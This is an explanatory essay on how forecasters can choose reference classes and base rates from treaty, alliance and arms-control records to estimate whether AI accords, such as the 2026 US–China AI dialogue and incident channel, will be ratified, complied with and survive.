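# Choosing historical agreements as a reference class for forecasting AI accords

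## What a forecaster is asked about an AI accord

An AI accord is an agreement about artificial intelligence between states, or between a state and AI companies. Most existing accords are declarations, pledges or arrangements to talk, though a few proposed ones would be legally binding. Officials, investors and AI developers planning around an accord want to know how likely it is to take effect, whether the parties will do what they promised, and whether it will still exist in a few years. A forecaster answers with a probability. For events that recur, the forecaster can look up how often they have happened before, but accords on the risks of advanced AI go back only to about 2023. The forecaster therefore has to use the record of older agreements on other subjects, and much of the answer depends on which agreements the forecaster chooses.

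Three examples show the range of things that a forecaster may have to judge.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers the whole arrangement in three sentences. The arrangement is not based on a treaty, and it requires the two countries only to meet and to keep the channel open.

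A summit declaration on AI safety is a short text that many governments endorse at an international meeting. In it, they state shared concerns and promise to cooperate, for instance on testing AI models. It is not legally binding, and usually nobody is assigned to check whether the governments keep their promises.

The last example is a hypothetical treaty in which the United States, China and other states limit the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. It would be legally binding and require the parties to stop their own companies from doing something valuable. It would also provide for verification, which is how parties check whether others are complying, using methods from satellites to on-site inspection.

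### Base rates and the outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information a forecaster can use. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, knowledge of the author, style and plot is singular information, and the past sales of similar novels are distributional information, or base-rate data. Those past novels form a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the present one for their record to inform the forecast. The share of them that sold more than 15,000 copies is the base rate for exceeding that figure.

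Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, or evidence about the particular case, even when it is scanty and unreliable. They recommended an "external approach", now called the outside view, in which a forecaster treats the case as one of many and asks how such cases usually turn out before asking what is special about this one. For the US–China channel, the singular information includes Donald Trump's warmth towards Xi Jinping at their September meeting and the opinion of Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported both. A forecaster taking the outside view sets them aside at first and asks how long such channels between rival powers have lasted.

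The forecaster then adjusts the class average using the singular information, giving it more weight the better impressions of that sort have predicted outcomes. Suppose the publisher's hunch is 12,000 copies, the average for the class is 4,000, and the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell more 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn that 80% into a rough index of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and move the estimate that fraction of the way from the average to the hunch: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. A publisher whose hunches had no relation to sales should predict 4,000 for every book. The formula was written for quantities such as sales, but the same reasoning applies to probabilities. A forecaster who has no evidence that cordial summits lead to lasting agreements should stay near the base rate even after a very cordial summit.

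There are two reasons to start from the class. First, a plan can fail in many unlikely ways, and people who go through them one by one tend not to add them up. If each of ten independent events (an election, a spying scandal, a tariff dispute and so on) has a 5% chance of wrecking an accord, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Second, people tend to be overconfident. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges that they thought 98% certain to contain the true value, and the value typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, probably because they face the same kind of problem daily and soon learn the answer, which is practice that nobody gets with AI accords.

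Kahneman and Tversky noted that nobody had yet tested their procedures systematically, and they said only that base rates give some protection against completely unrealistic predictions.

### One accord, many classes

Every case belongs to more than one class. A novel, for example, can be grouped with its author's other books, with books on its topic or with hardcover novels, and each class has its own sales record. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) writes that it arises when the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. Many had thought this was a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in a series of cases. Hájek argues that the rival theories face versions of the problem too, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster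 can't avoid the problem by calling the number a personal judgement.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, as a lender does with loan applicants. These tools cannot solve it for an individual case, such as a forecast about one AI accord.

The US–China dialogue fits more than one reference class. Two months before the September agreement, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, described what experts wanted from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would place some limits on AI development in both countries, which MacCarthy and Schonander compared to an arms control deal. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thought the dialogue could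 become a mechanism for managing crises. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted a regular exchange between technical experts, without bargaining, which might in time grow into something like the networks through which specialised regulators in different countries keep in touch. Each of these suggests a different reference class. The September text then combined a dialogue with an incident channel, so at least two of the classes apply to the same arrangement. If crisis channels had lasted ten years in eight cases out of ten, and expert dialogues in three out of ten (both figures are invented), the forecaster would start from either 80% or 30%, depending on the class chosen, before considering anything specific to AI.

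A forecaster could narrow the class, say to technology agreements between rival great powers, but few cases would remain. If the cases are treated as independent, a 60% survival rate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 2 percentage points when it comes from 500 agreements and about 22 points when it comes from five. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same trade-off in choosing a reference class for a novel. The widest class of books gives the best-measured distribution but may be too mixed to compare with the novel, while the author's own earlier books make the closest comparison but may not cover the range of what could happen. They leaned towards the middle option, books on the same topic. The middle option is much less obvious for a treaty on training runs.

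One could also argue that AI accords have no reference class, because nothing like AI has come up before. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasting problems are essentially unique, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found. As a partial remedy, they suggested changing the quantity being forecast. The percentages by which two unrelated technology projects overran their budgets, for example, are easier to compare than their development costs. Similarly, a forecaster cannot learn from earlier treaties how much computing power states will allow for training in 2030, but can ask of almost any agreement whether a party walks out within five years.

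Kahneman later advised against relying on a single class. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), he guessed that Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford, whom he called the expert on the question, would recommend looking at the statistics of several classes. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, but if not, the forecaster has to think further and needs a way to pool the rates, or combine them into one probability.

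This freedom invites abuse. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complains that people now use "outside view" for many things besides reference class forecasting, including analogies, extrapolated trends, deference to experts, and even a general suspicion of strange-sounding claims. The label makes all of them seem as respectable as a counted frequency. Predicting that a treaty on AI training will work because the ozone treaty worked is an analogy with one case, and citing five hand-picked arms treaties that failed is little better.

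Kokotajlo proposes dropping the phrase and naming the method actually used. For a forecaster who means reference class forecasting, that implies naming the class, stating the criteria for inclusion, and counting every case that meets them, including the inconvenient ones. The count can be rough. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman recalls asking a colleague named Seymour how other teams with a similar project had fared. Seymour estimated from memory that 40% had failed and that the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman thought the estimate was unscientific but a reasonable basis for a first prediction. A forecaster who follows these steps can still choose a class that suits a conclusion, but other people can see the choice and try a different one.

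### The stages at which an accord can fail

"Will the accord work?" is several questions, because an accord can fail at several points. It may never get past the proposal stage, where the training treaty is now. A military agreement that accompanied the AI dialogue in September was also at this stage, because the two armed forces had only agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

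The next stage is signature, or an announcement for less formal accords. The least formal announcements may be only an official's account of a conversation. For example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

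A treaty must then enter into force, which is when its legal obligations begin. This normally requires enough states to ratify it, which means formally consenting to it after getting any approval their own law requires. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Declarations and dialogues have no such stage, so the rate at which treaties fail at this stage is irrelevant to forecasting them.

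Implementation is the practical work of passing laws, appointing officials and installing equipment. The incident channel still had to be implemented in mid-November 2026, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. Accords can fail at this stage without any bad faith. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the talks drifted towards politics and trade and stalled.

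The forecaster is then asked about continued compliance, which means that the parties keep doing what the agreement requires, and survival, which means that the agreement is still in force and in use at a stated date. Compliance does not guarantee survival, because a state can honour every clause and then withdraw lawfully. An agreement can also be dormant, which means that it still exists formally but everyone has stopped meeting or acting under it. Counts of treaty exits therefore measure only part of survival, and they do not measure compliance.

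A forecast depends heavily on the stage at which the question starts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a proposed treaty has a 30% chance of being signed. Once signed, it has an 80% chance of entering into force. Once in force, it has a 90% chance of being implemented, and if it is implemented, there is a 70% chance that the parties are still keeping it after five years. The proposal's chance of passing all four stages is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 15%. For a treaty already in force, the chance of passing the remaining two is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Lists of treaties in force leave out proposals that failed earlier, so a forecaster who applies a survival rate from such a list to a new proposal will be far too optimistic.

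Wording also matters. The next round of the AI dialogue is to take place "in November 2026" in the Chinese text and "by November 2026" in the White House version, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A meeting in October would have satisfied only the White House wording.

### Four families of precedent

Most of the argument about where to borrow a record concerns four families of agreement.

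Arms control is usually the first reference class people consider. The states that matter most for AI are nuclear-armed rivals, each afraid that the other will gain a military advantage, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on dangerous technology under much the same conditions. Most experience with intrusive verification between adversaries, which the training treaty would need, also comes from arms control.

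At first glance, environmental treaties seem like a good reference class for AI accords. Private firms produce the pollution, the harm crosses borders, the science is unsettled when negotiations begin, and governments have to impose costs on their own industries. Much of this is also true of AI. The most cited success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

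In export control regimes, supplier states coordinate what they will license for sale abroad. These regimes deal with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications and include AI models and the chips that train them. In a regime like the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, each government applies the controls to its own companies through its own law, and an AI accord would probably have to work similarly. However, these regimes mostly restrict sales to outsiders, and they do not limit what members may build.

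Soft law, meaning written commitments that states or firms make without legal obligation, resembles AI accords in form, whatever its subject. Most existing AI accords are soft law, so it is a strong candidate for the default class for a summit declaration and for the US–China dialogue. One example from within AI is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander, who offer this example as a model, think that neither leader's restraint depended on the other's and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, the statement has little depth, meaning that it requires little change from what the parties would have done anyway. A forecaster could be close to certain that both will comply with it, but would learn almost nothing from it about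 a treaty that made both countries stop a training run.

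## Defining compliance and survival, and taking a starting rate from all treaties

The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons would score close to 100% for compliance and perhaps close to zero for effect, meaning how much an agreement changes what would have happened without it. Its survival is hard to score because neither side has anything to withdraw from. A forecaster has to decide which of these outcomes to predict before looking up a rate, and that choice often changes the forecast more than any later adjustment.

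Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, criticizes international relations scholars for lumping exit and breach together as "defection". A state that leaves under a treaty's exit clause gives up its seat and its say in future rules, whereas a state that cheats normally stays a member. Survival is much easier to count than compliance. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compares US agreements by how long they last, partly because breaches of a tax treaty and a nuclear treaty are so hard to compare. Most large counts cover exits and endings for the same reason.

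### Whether a good compliance record means much

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that states keep most of their agreements most of the time. Governments help to draft treaties and can refuse to sign them, so the terms usually suit them. Officials then follow a treaty by routine, because deciding each time whether to obey would take too much effort, and they generally feel some obligation to obey. On this view, most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or the time governments need to change their practices. Chayes and Chayes offered the tendency to comply as a working assumption and did not claim to have measured it.

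George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that the good compliance record proves little, because most agreements are shallow. If a treaty lets two states build the weapons they had planned to build anyway, both will comply without enforcement. The deeper the treaty, the more each party can gain by cheating while the others comply, and the stronger the threat of punishment has to be. States that cannot punish each other therefore tend to sign shallow agreements. The record would show high compliance with little enforcement even if enforcement mattered a great deal for deep agreements.

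The two sides nearly agree on how often states comply, but they disagree about what would happen if agreements required more, and an overall compliance rate cannot settle that. The high rate applies to a summit declaration on AI safety whichever side is right, because such a declaration requires little. It applies to a treaty limiting training runs only if Chayes and Chayes are right.

Jana von Stein identified a further problem in 2005 by studying the International Monetary Fund's rule against restricting certain payments abroad. Governments that had accepted the rule complied with it more than governments that had not, but the two groups already differed before any government accepted it. Once von Stein accounted for those differences, the rule itself seemed to have much less effect. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises because the states that join a treaty are not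 a random sample. A compliance rate taken from volunteers can still be used to forecast the behavior of other volunteers, who will probably comply for the reasons that made them volunteer. But a training treaty needs the United States and China whether or not they are the sort of states that would comply, so a rate taken from volunteers is too high for it.

The broadest evidence on whether treaties achieve their aims is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and pooled the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Only trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended, although enforcement clauses showed some promise in other areas. This result fits the view that most treaties are shallow. But Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked more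 through socialisation and norms than through longer-term legal processes, which is closer to Chayes and Chayes's view.

None of this gives a forecaster a base rate, because a pooled average over studies is not the share of treaties that failed. The synthesis is a reason to start with a low probability on a question such as "Will the accord reduce the number of dangerous training runs?" It has almost no bearing on whether the parties will comply, since a treaty can show no effect even when every party complies with it.

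### How allies behave in war

Estimates of how often military allies comply vary widely with the definition of compliance, even when researchers study much the same history. Storm (2023) compares several estimates in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Two early statistical studies measured how often states joined their allies' wars, and found rates of only 27% and 23%. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues instead examined what each treaty promised. Many required only neutrality or consultation, and others applied only to certain enemies. The South-East Asian alliance SEATO, for example, obliged the United States to act only against communist aggression, so the Americans broke no SEATO promise when they stayed out of India's war with Pakistan in 1971. Measuring allies against their actual promises, Leeds and her colleagues found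 that they had honoured 74.5% of the commitments tested by war between 1816 and 1944.

Leeds reported about the same rate in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) and examined why states violated the other quarter of their commitments. Alliances are hard to form, so governments mostly form the ones they expect to keep. Violations were more likely after a change in a state's power or in how it made policy. Major powers and non-democracies also violated their commitments more often. The United States and China are both major powers, and China is not a democracy, so even within this class a forecaster should give them a starting compliance rate below the average.

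Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, then extended the count to 2003, and the rate fell to 50%. For defence pacts it was 41%. The fall comes from the added years. Storm finds 59 tests in their data before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on, and gives a rate of about 14%, which matches 6 kept promises in the 43 later tests. If 6 is the right count, allies kept about 36 of the 59 earlier promises, or 61%.

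One reading is that allies have become far less faithful. There are reasons to doubt it:

- To count as keeping a defence promise, an ally has to enter the war, which in these data means sending at least 1,000 troops or losing 100 in battle. Weapons, bases and shows of force count for nothing.
- Newer treaties are vaguer. Most American ones require each party only to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution, and it is unclear that this obliges anyone to fight.
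- Wars between states put 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 to the test, but only 19% of those active afterwards. An alliance that scares off every attacker never enters the count.
- One war can trigger several promises, so the 43 tests are not 43 independent cases.

These rules can give odd results. Under them, the United States faced five tests between 1945 and 2003 and failed all of them. Two came from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, when the United States had promised to defend both countries and could not have fought for one without attacking the other.

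A state can also look reliable because its promises are rarely tested. Nieman and Gibler, in a guest post for Political Violence at a Glance, argue that democracies may look like better allies only because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody calls on them to keep their promises. The US–China incident channel will raise the same difficulty, because if no serious AI incident happens, nobody will find out whether either side would have answered a call.

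### From a share of treaties to a yearly rate

Counts of exits look much more reassuring. Helfer found 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or 4.8%. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* used a larger set of 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. It includes 1,430 withdrawals, but many were coordinated, like the joint winding-up of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. Only 572, or about 0.8% of ratifications, were unilateral, meaning that one state left while others remained bound. Of those unilateral withdrawals, 222 were initial exits, which Schmidt separates out because one departure makes others more likely.

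Which of these to use depends on the question. Many exits are administrative, as when a state leaves an old labour convention because it has joined the replacement, and a forecaster worried about an accord's collapse should exclude them. Exit rates also differ by subject. Nine of the 244 security treaties in the data had an initial exit (roughly 4%), compared with 121 of the 1,049 economic treaties (about 12%). Bang-Jensen's 2022 dissertation, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, which counts over 4,800 withdrawals from 1919 to 2019, also finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones.

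The 0.8% is the share of ratifications that had ended in a unilateral exit by the time the count stopped, not the chance of exit per year. Some of the ratifications counted had been in force for 60 years and others for a few months. A forecast for a fixed period needs a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agreement still in force at the start of a year ends during that year. The forecaster calculates it by dividing the number of endings by the total number of years that all the agreements were in force.

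If the ratifications in Schmidt's data had been in force for 20 years on average, the exposure would be 74,255 × 20, or about 1.5 million years, and the hazard would be 572 ÷ 1.5 million, or about 0.04% a year. If the average had been two years, the same 0.8% would imply a hazard ten times as high. In Helfer's data, at least one state had left 14% of the treaties concluded in 1945–1949, but only 3.5% of all the treaties concluded since 1945. Exposure helps explain this difference, because the oldest treaties had had the most time for a state to leave. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, which is also possible.

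These rates describe one state's membership in a treaty that can continue without it. A two-party agreement ends when either side leaves. Helfer excludes bilateral treaties partly for that reason, and notes that exits from them are much more common. The US–China channel therefore needs a different count.

Nyarko's is closer. It covers 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, about 6% of them multilateral, and follows each one year by year, which gives 129,518 yearly observations. About 20% of the agreements ended, or roughly 1,590, so the hazard is 1,590 ÷ 129,518, or 1.2% a year. At that rate, the chance of lasting five years is 0.988^5, or about 94%. The agreements that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average, but that average can't be used to predict how long a new agreement will last, because the other 80% were still running when the data stopped. An ending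 also isn't always a failure. The nuclear arms treaty START I, for example, left the list because it expired.

Nyarko mainly wanted to compare treaties in the American sense, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, with executive agreements, which do not. Using a statistical model, Nyarko estimates that a typical agreement made in 1982 (a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan) had a 15% chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty, and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. The difference persisted after controls for subject, partner country, president and the balance of the Senate. Nyarko argues that a president who goes to the trouble of winning over the Senate probably means to keep the promise. If that is right, the form is partly a sign of commitment, and making an accord a treaty would not make it last if the president had little commitment to it.

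International organisations provide another rate. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 of them from 1909 to 2014. About a quarter (136) died, but deaths made up only 0.7% of the yearly observations.

| What may end | Share that ended | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|---|
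| One state's membership of a multilateral treaty, unilateral exits only (Schmidt) | 0.8% | about 0.04% (assuming 20 years' exposure) | 99.8% |
| One state's membership of a multilateral treaty, all exits (Helfer) | 4.8% | 0.1–0.3% in most periods | about 99% |
| An international organisation (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) | about 25% | 0.7% | 97% |
| A US agreement of any kind (Nyarko) | 20% | 1.2% | 94% |
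| A typical US treaty (Nyarko) | 15% in 30 years | 0.5% | 97% |
| A typical US executive agreement (Nyarko) | 50% in 30 years | 2.3% | 89% |

The last two rows assume a constant annual hazard, which is only roughly true of real agreements. For the US–China channel, 89% is the most sensible starting rate, though it is probably too high, since an executive agreement is legally binding and the channel does not rest on any treaty. The training treaty could start at 97%, but only once it is in force. For a summit declaration, formal survival is hardly worth forecasting, because declarations have no expiry date and governments seldom renounce them.

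### Agreements that outlive their use

All the figures in the table count a dormant agreement as alive, at least for a while. In the data that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas use, an organisation counts as dead when it falls below three members, dissolves its secretariat or goes ten years without a full meeting. Under the last test, a body that never meets again after its first session still counts as alive nine years later. Treaty lists are even more lenient, since a treaty can stay on them indefinitely without anyone acting under it. They also miss states that stop complying without giving notice. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite work by Julia Gray on "zombie" organisations, which carry on after they have stopped delivering much to their members.

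Watching for withdrawals would miss most deaths of organisations, since only 7% of those that died had previously lost a member that way. On average, a withdrawal did not raise the risk of death, but the departure of a founding member did. Organisations that lost an economically powerful member were more likely to survive, perhaps because the remaining members reformed the organisation or became more united. That offers little reassurance about an arrangement with only two members, both of them founders and both powerful.

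Nobody seems to have a dormancy rate for arrangements like the one the United States and China made in September 2026. That rate would have to come from a count of earlier dialogues and hotlines. Without it, the forecaster should at least not treat 89% as the chance that the two sides will still be talking.

### Whether the recent American exits change the rate

All these counts stop before 2025. In January of that year Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and in January 2026 he directed withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements in a single memorandum. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count just over 400 withdrawals announced by all states from international organisations between 1913 and 2022, or about four a year. The comparison is loose, because many of the 66 are offices or programmes within the United Nations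 that would not count as separate organisations in their data. Even so, the older rates are surely too low for multilateral agreements that this administration inherited.

They may not be far off for other states. Bang-Jensen finds that exits peak during global transitions such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. A long-run average is therefore too low in some periods and too high in others, and a forecaster who thinks the late 2020s are another transition has a reason to go above it. But many departures are temporary. In 40% of the cases that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied, the state later rejoined, as the United States did in 2003 after leaving UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984. Whether a state is a member on a given date is therefore a different question from whether it ever leaves.

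The evidence is weaker still for the US–China channel. The current administration has been leaving agreements made by other governments, but it made this one and may well want to keep it. The larger risk could come in January 2029, when a new president takes office. Good Authority's *Allies can't rely on America like they used to* describes a 2009 study by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel, which found that leaders were less likely to honour an alliance if their base of support differed from that of the leader who had signed it. The effect disappeared among democracies, which suggests that a new president should not matter much, but the American exits of 2025 and 2026 are a reason not to rely on that exception.

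Doubling the annual hazard for executive agreements from 2.3% to 4.6% would lower the chance of lasting five years from 89% to 79%. The factor of two is a guess, but a factor of roughly that size seems reasonable for an accord that depends on the US government. The correction is substantial, but much smaller than the jump from about 25% to 75% in the early alliance counts, which came largely from checking what the allies had promised.

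### A question for the US–China channel

A forecast about the channel needs a resolution criterion, a rule for deciding afterwards whether the answer was yes or no. A criterion that excludes dormancy could read as follows.

*Will the AI dialogue and the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 both be in use on 30 September 2029?* The answer is yes only if all of these are true:

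1. On that date, neither government has a publicly announced decision in effect to end or suspend the dialogue or the channel.
2. Since 1 October 2028, officials of both governments have held at least one session of the dialogue, in person or by video, and both governments have publicly confirmed it.
3. Since 1 October 2028, the two sides have exchanged at least one message over the channel, either about an incident or as a test, and at least one government has publicly confirmed it.

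A replacement under another name counts if both governments describe it as the successor. A conversation about AI at a leaders' summit does not count as a session. If there is no public information, the answer is no.

The twelve-month window is strict, but an emergency channel that has gone a year without a test may well not work when needed. Because tests count as use, the question can still resolve as yes in a year without incidents. The main weakness is that the two governments might use the channel secretly, so the forecaster should allow some probability that the question resolves as no even though the channel works.

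Forecasting the first condition separately is also useful. In a made-up example, a forecaster who gives 90% to the first condition and 50% to all three is giving a 40% chance to an arrangement that nobody has cancelled but that shows no public sign of use.

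## Listing the cases without favouring famous treaties

Nyarko and Schmidt counted thousands of agreements, so no single treaty affects their rates much. A list of the agreements most like an AI accord may have only a few dozen entries, and the forecaster often has to compile it. Two errors can distort such a list.

Availability bias is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The treaties that come to mind are mostly the ones that historians and journalists wrote about. Counting only these can make the estimated success rate too high or too low, since people remember spectacular collapses as well as successes.

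Survivorship bias means counting only the agreements that passed some earlier stage, such as signature, entry into force or their first ten years. It usually makes the estimated success rate too high, because most of the missing cases are failures.

A list that omits minor agreements often omits failed proposals too. Hopmann (2026), in *The politics of agreements on arms control and disarmament*, reviews the major agreements that states have reached since the Second World War. That scope suits a chapter on how politics shapes negotiations, but a forecaster who used it to list cases would miss the minor agreements and the failed proposals.

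### The precedents that writers on AI use

Many proposals for international AI governance draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "nonproliferation", and kept those that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. Hatz left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations about AI, so the 43 come from people who had already found the comparison useful.

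The works deal with the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even if AI isn't much like a bomb. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and shows what to avoid. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. A single vivid case can do any of this even if it wasn't typical. Estimating a base rate requires the typical cases too, and Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts at international control, warned that they had only one case and a possibly biased historical record.

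The critics whom Hatz cites mostly point to differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software with uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and states do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. These differences are reasons to adjust a rate based on nuclear agreements, but a forecaster cannot use them to judge whether the agreements on the list were a fair sample of nuclear cases.

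The choice of period alone can reverse the forecast. The great powers failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, but in 1968 they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which nearly every state has since joined. Hatz finds that early works on AI often drew on the 1940s, while more recent ones draw on the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

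Lists of disasters have the same weakness, since people have less reason to cite a disaster that led to nothing. Those who hope an AI accident would shock governments into a treaty can cite Chernobyl, after which states negotiated two binding conventions within five months. But the Fukushima accident of 2011, which had the same maximum severity rating, led only to a non-binding action plan, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no international agreement. Studying the disasters that discussions of AI governance often cite is a fair way to test the claims in those discussions, but it cannot show how often disasters lead to treaties.

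### What drops out before entry into force

The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, is probably the closest nuclear precedent for a treaty limiting training runs. It would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Because the plan never became an agreement, a forecaster who works from a list of agreements will count the NPT and miss the plan. Availability bias does not explain this omission, since writers on AI know the plan well.

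Fewer people remember the agreement that adapted the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe to the period after the Cold War. The parties signed it in 1999, and *Arms control and disarmament agreements*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists it as "not in force".

Leaving out unratified treaties can also hide successes. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons in 1979, but the United States did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021) describes how Presidents Carter and Reagan nevertheless agreed to stay within its limits. A forecaster interested in compliance would therefore count SALT II as at least a partial success, even though it is a failure for one interested in ratification.

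Other agreements do enter into force, but only after a long delay. The treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone opened for signature in 1996 and entered into force in 2009, so a forecaster counting cases in 2005 would have scored it as a failure.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) uses a database at Uppsala University to study how often states sign treaties but don't ratify them. Among states that had signed, 28% had not ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, compared with 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty. All three treaties are in force anyway, so a forecaster can't use these shares of states as the share of treaties that fail. The training treaty could fail even if a much smaller share of signatories didn't ratify it, because the United States or China could wreck it by staying out.

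Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the gap and a treaty's number of verification mechanisms, whether it had dispute procedures, or whether it had two parties or many. A handful of agreements account for most of the gap, so their test could easily have missed a modest effect. From individual cases and earlier research, they conclude that domestic politics probably matters most. In the United States, the Senate's two-thirds rule is an unusually high hurdle, and the longer a treaty waits, the more likely a new government is to take over before the vote. Careful drafting is therefore a weak reason to expect the training treaty to be ratified.

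### A procedure for making the list

A forecaster can reduce both errors by settling most of the choices before seeing the results.

1. Write the inclusion rule before looking up how any case ended. The rule should state the subject, the period, the parties and the stage at which a case enters the list. For the training treaty it might be "every formal proposal since 1945 to limit a weapon or a militarily useful technology that would have bound at least two rival great powers". Schwab, in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, wrote down criteria of this kind before comparing nuclear agreements with others. One of them keeps only agreements from 1963 onwards, so any reader can see that the failures of the 1940s are missing.
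2. Draw the cases from a dataset that somebody else compiled, and take every case that fits the rule.
3. Keep failed proposals in the denominator (the number of cases one divides by) if the accord in question is itself still a proposal. The US–China incident channel is past that stage, so its denominator should be all the channels that governments announced, including any that never opened.
4. Calculate the rate again without the famous cases, and report both figures. An outside list can settle which cases are famous. The Arms Control Association, for instance, has short guides to about twenty well-known agreements and proposals. Famous failures have to go along with famous successes.

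### What two datasets include and omit

Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* best fits the third step. It covers arms control agreements proposed since 1945 and gives any dates of signature and entry into force, so readers can see how far each proposal got.

Kreps built the dataset to study cooperation on nuclear security, and most of the entries that Budlong discusses concern nuclear weapons. Some entries are not treaties, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary export control regime. However, Budlong notes that the dataset omits the 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. These omissions matter because the list is short and both agreements failed. The Agreed Framework collapsed, and the United States left the Iran deal after three years.

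The Uppsala database covers a longer period. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes it as an overview of arms control agreements since 1817, and an analysis of oversight by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) puts the number at 128. It includes the Iran deal and tracks which states have signed, ratified or withdrawn, so a forecaster can use it to study what happens after signature. It can't be used to calculate how often proposals become agreements, because it leaves out plans that never did. Its counts can also be out of date. It shows 33 states that had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while newer UN records show 25.

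*Treaties 1949 to 2020 (N=1000) Treaty Gridlock Analysis* (Peake, 2022) provides data on 1,000 treaties that US presidents sent to the Senate. It therefore omits treaties that a president signed but did not submit.

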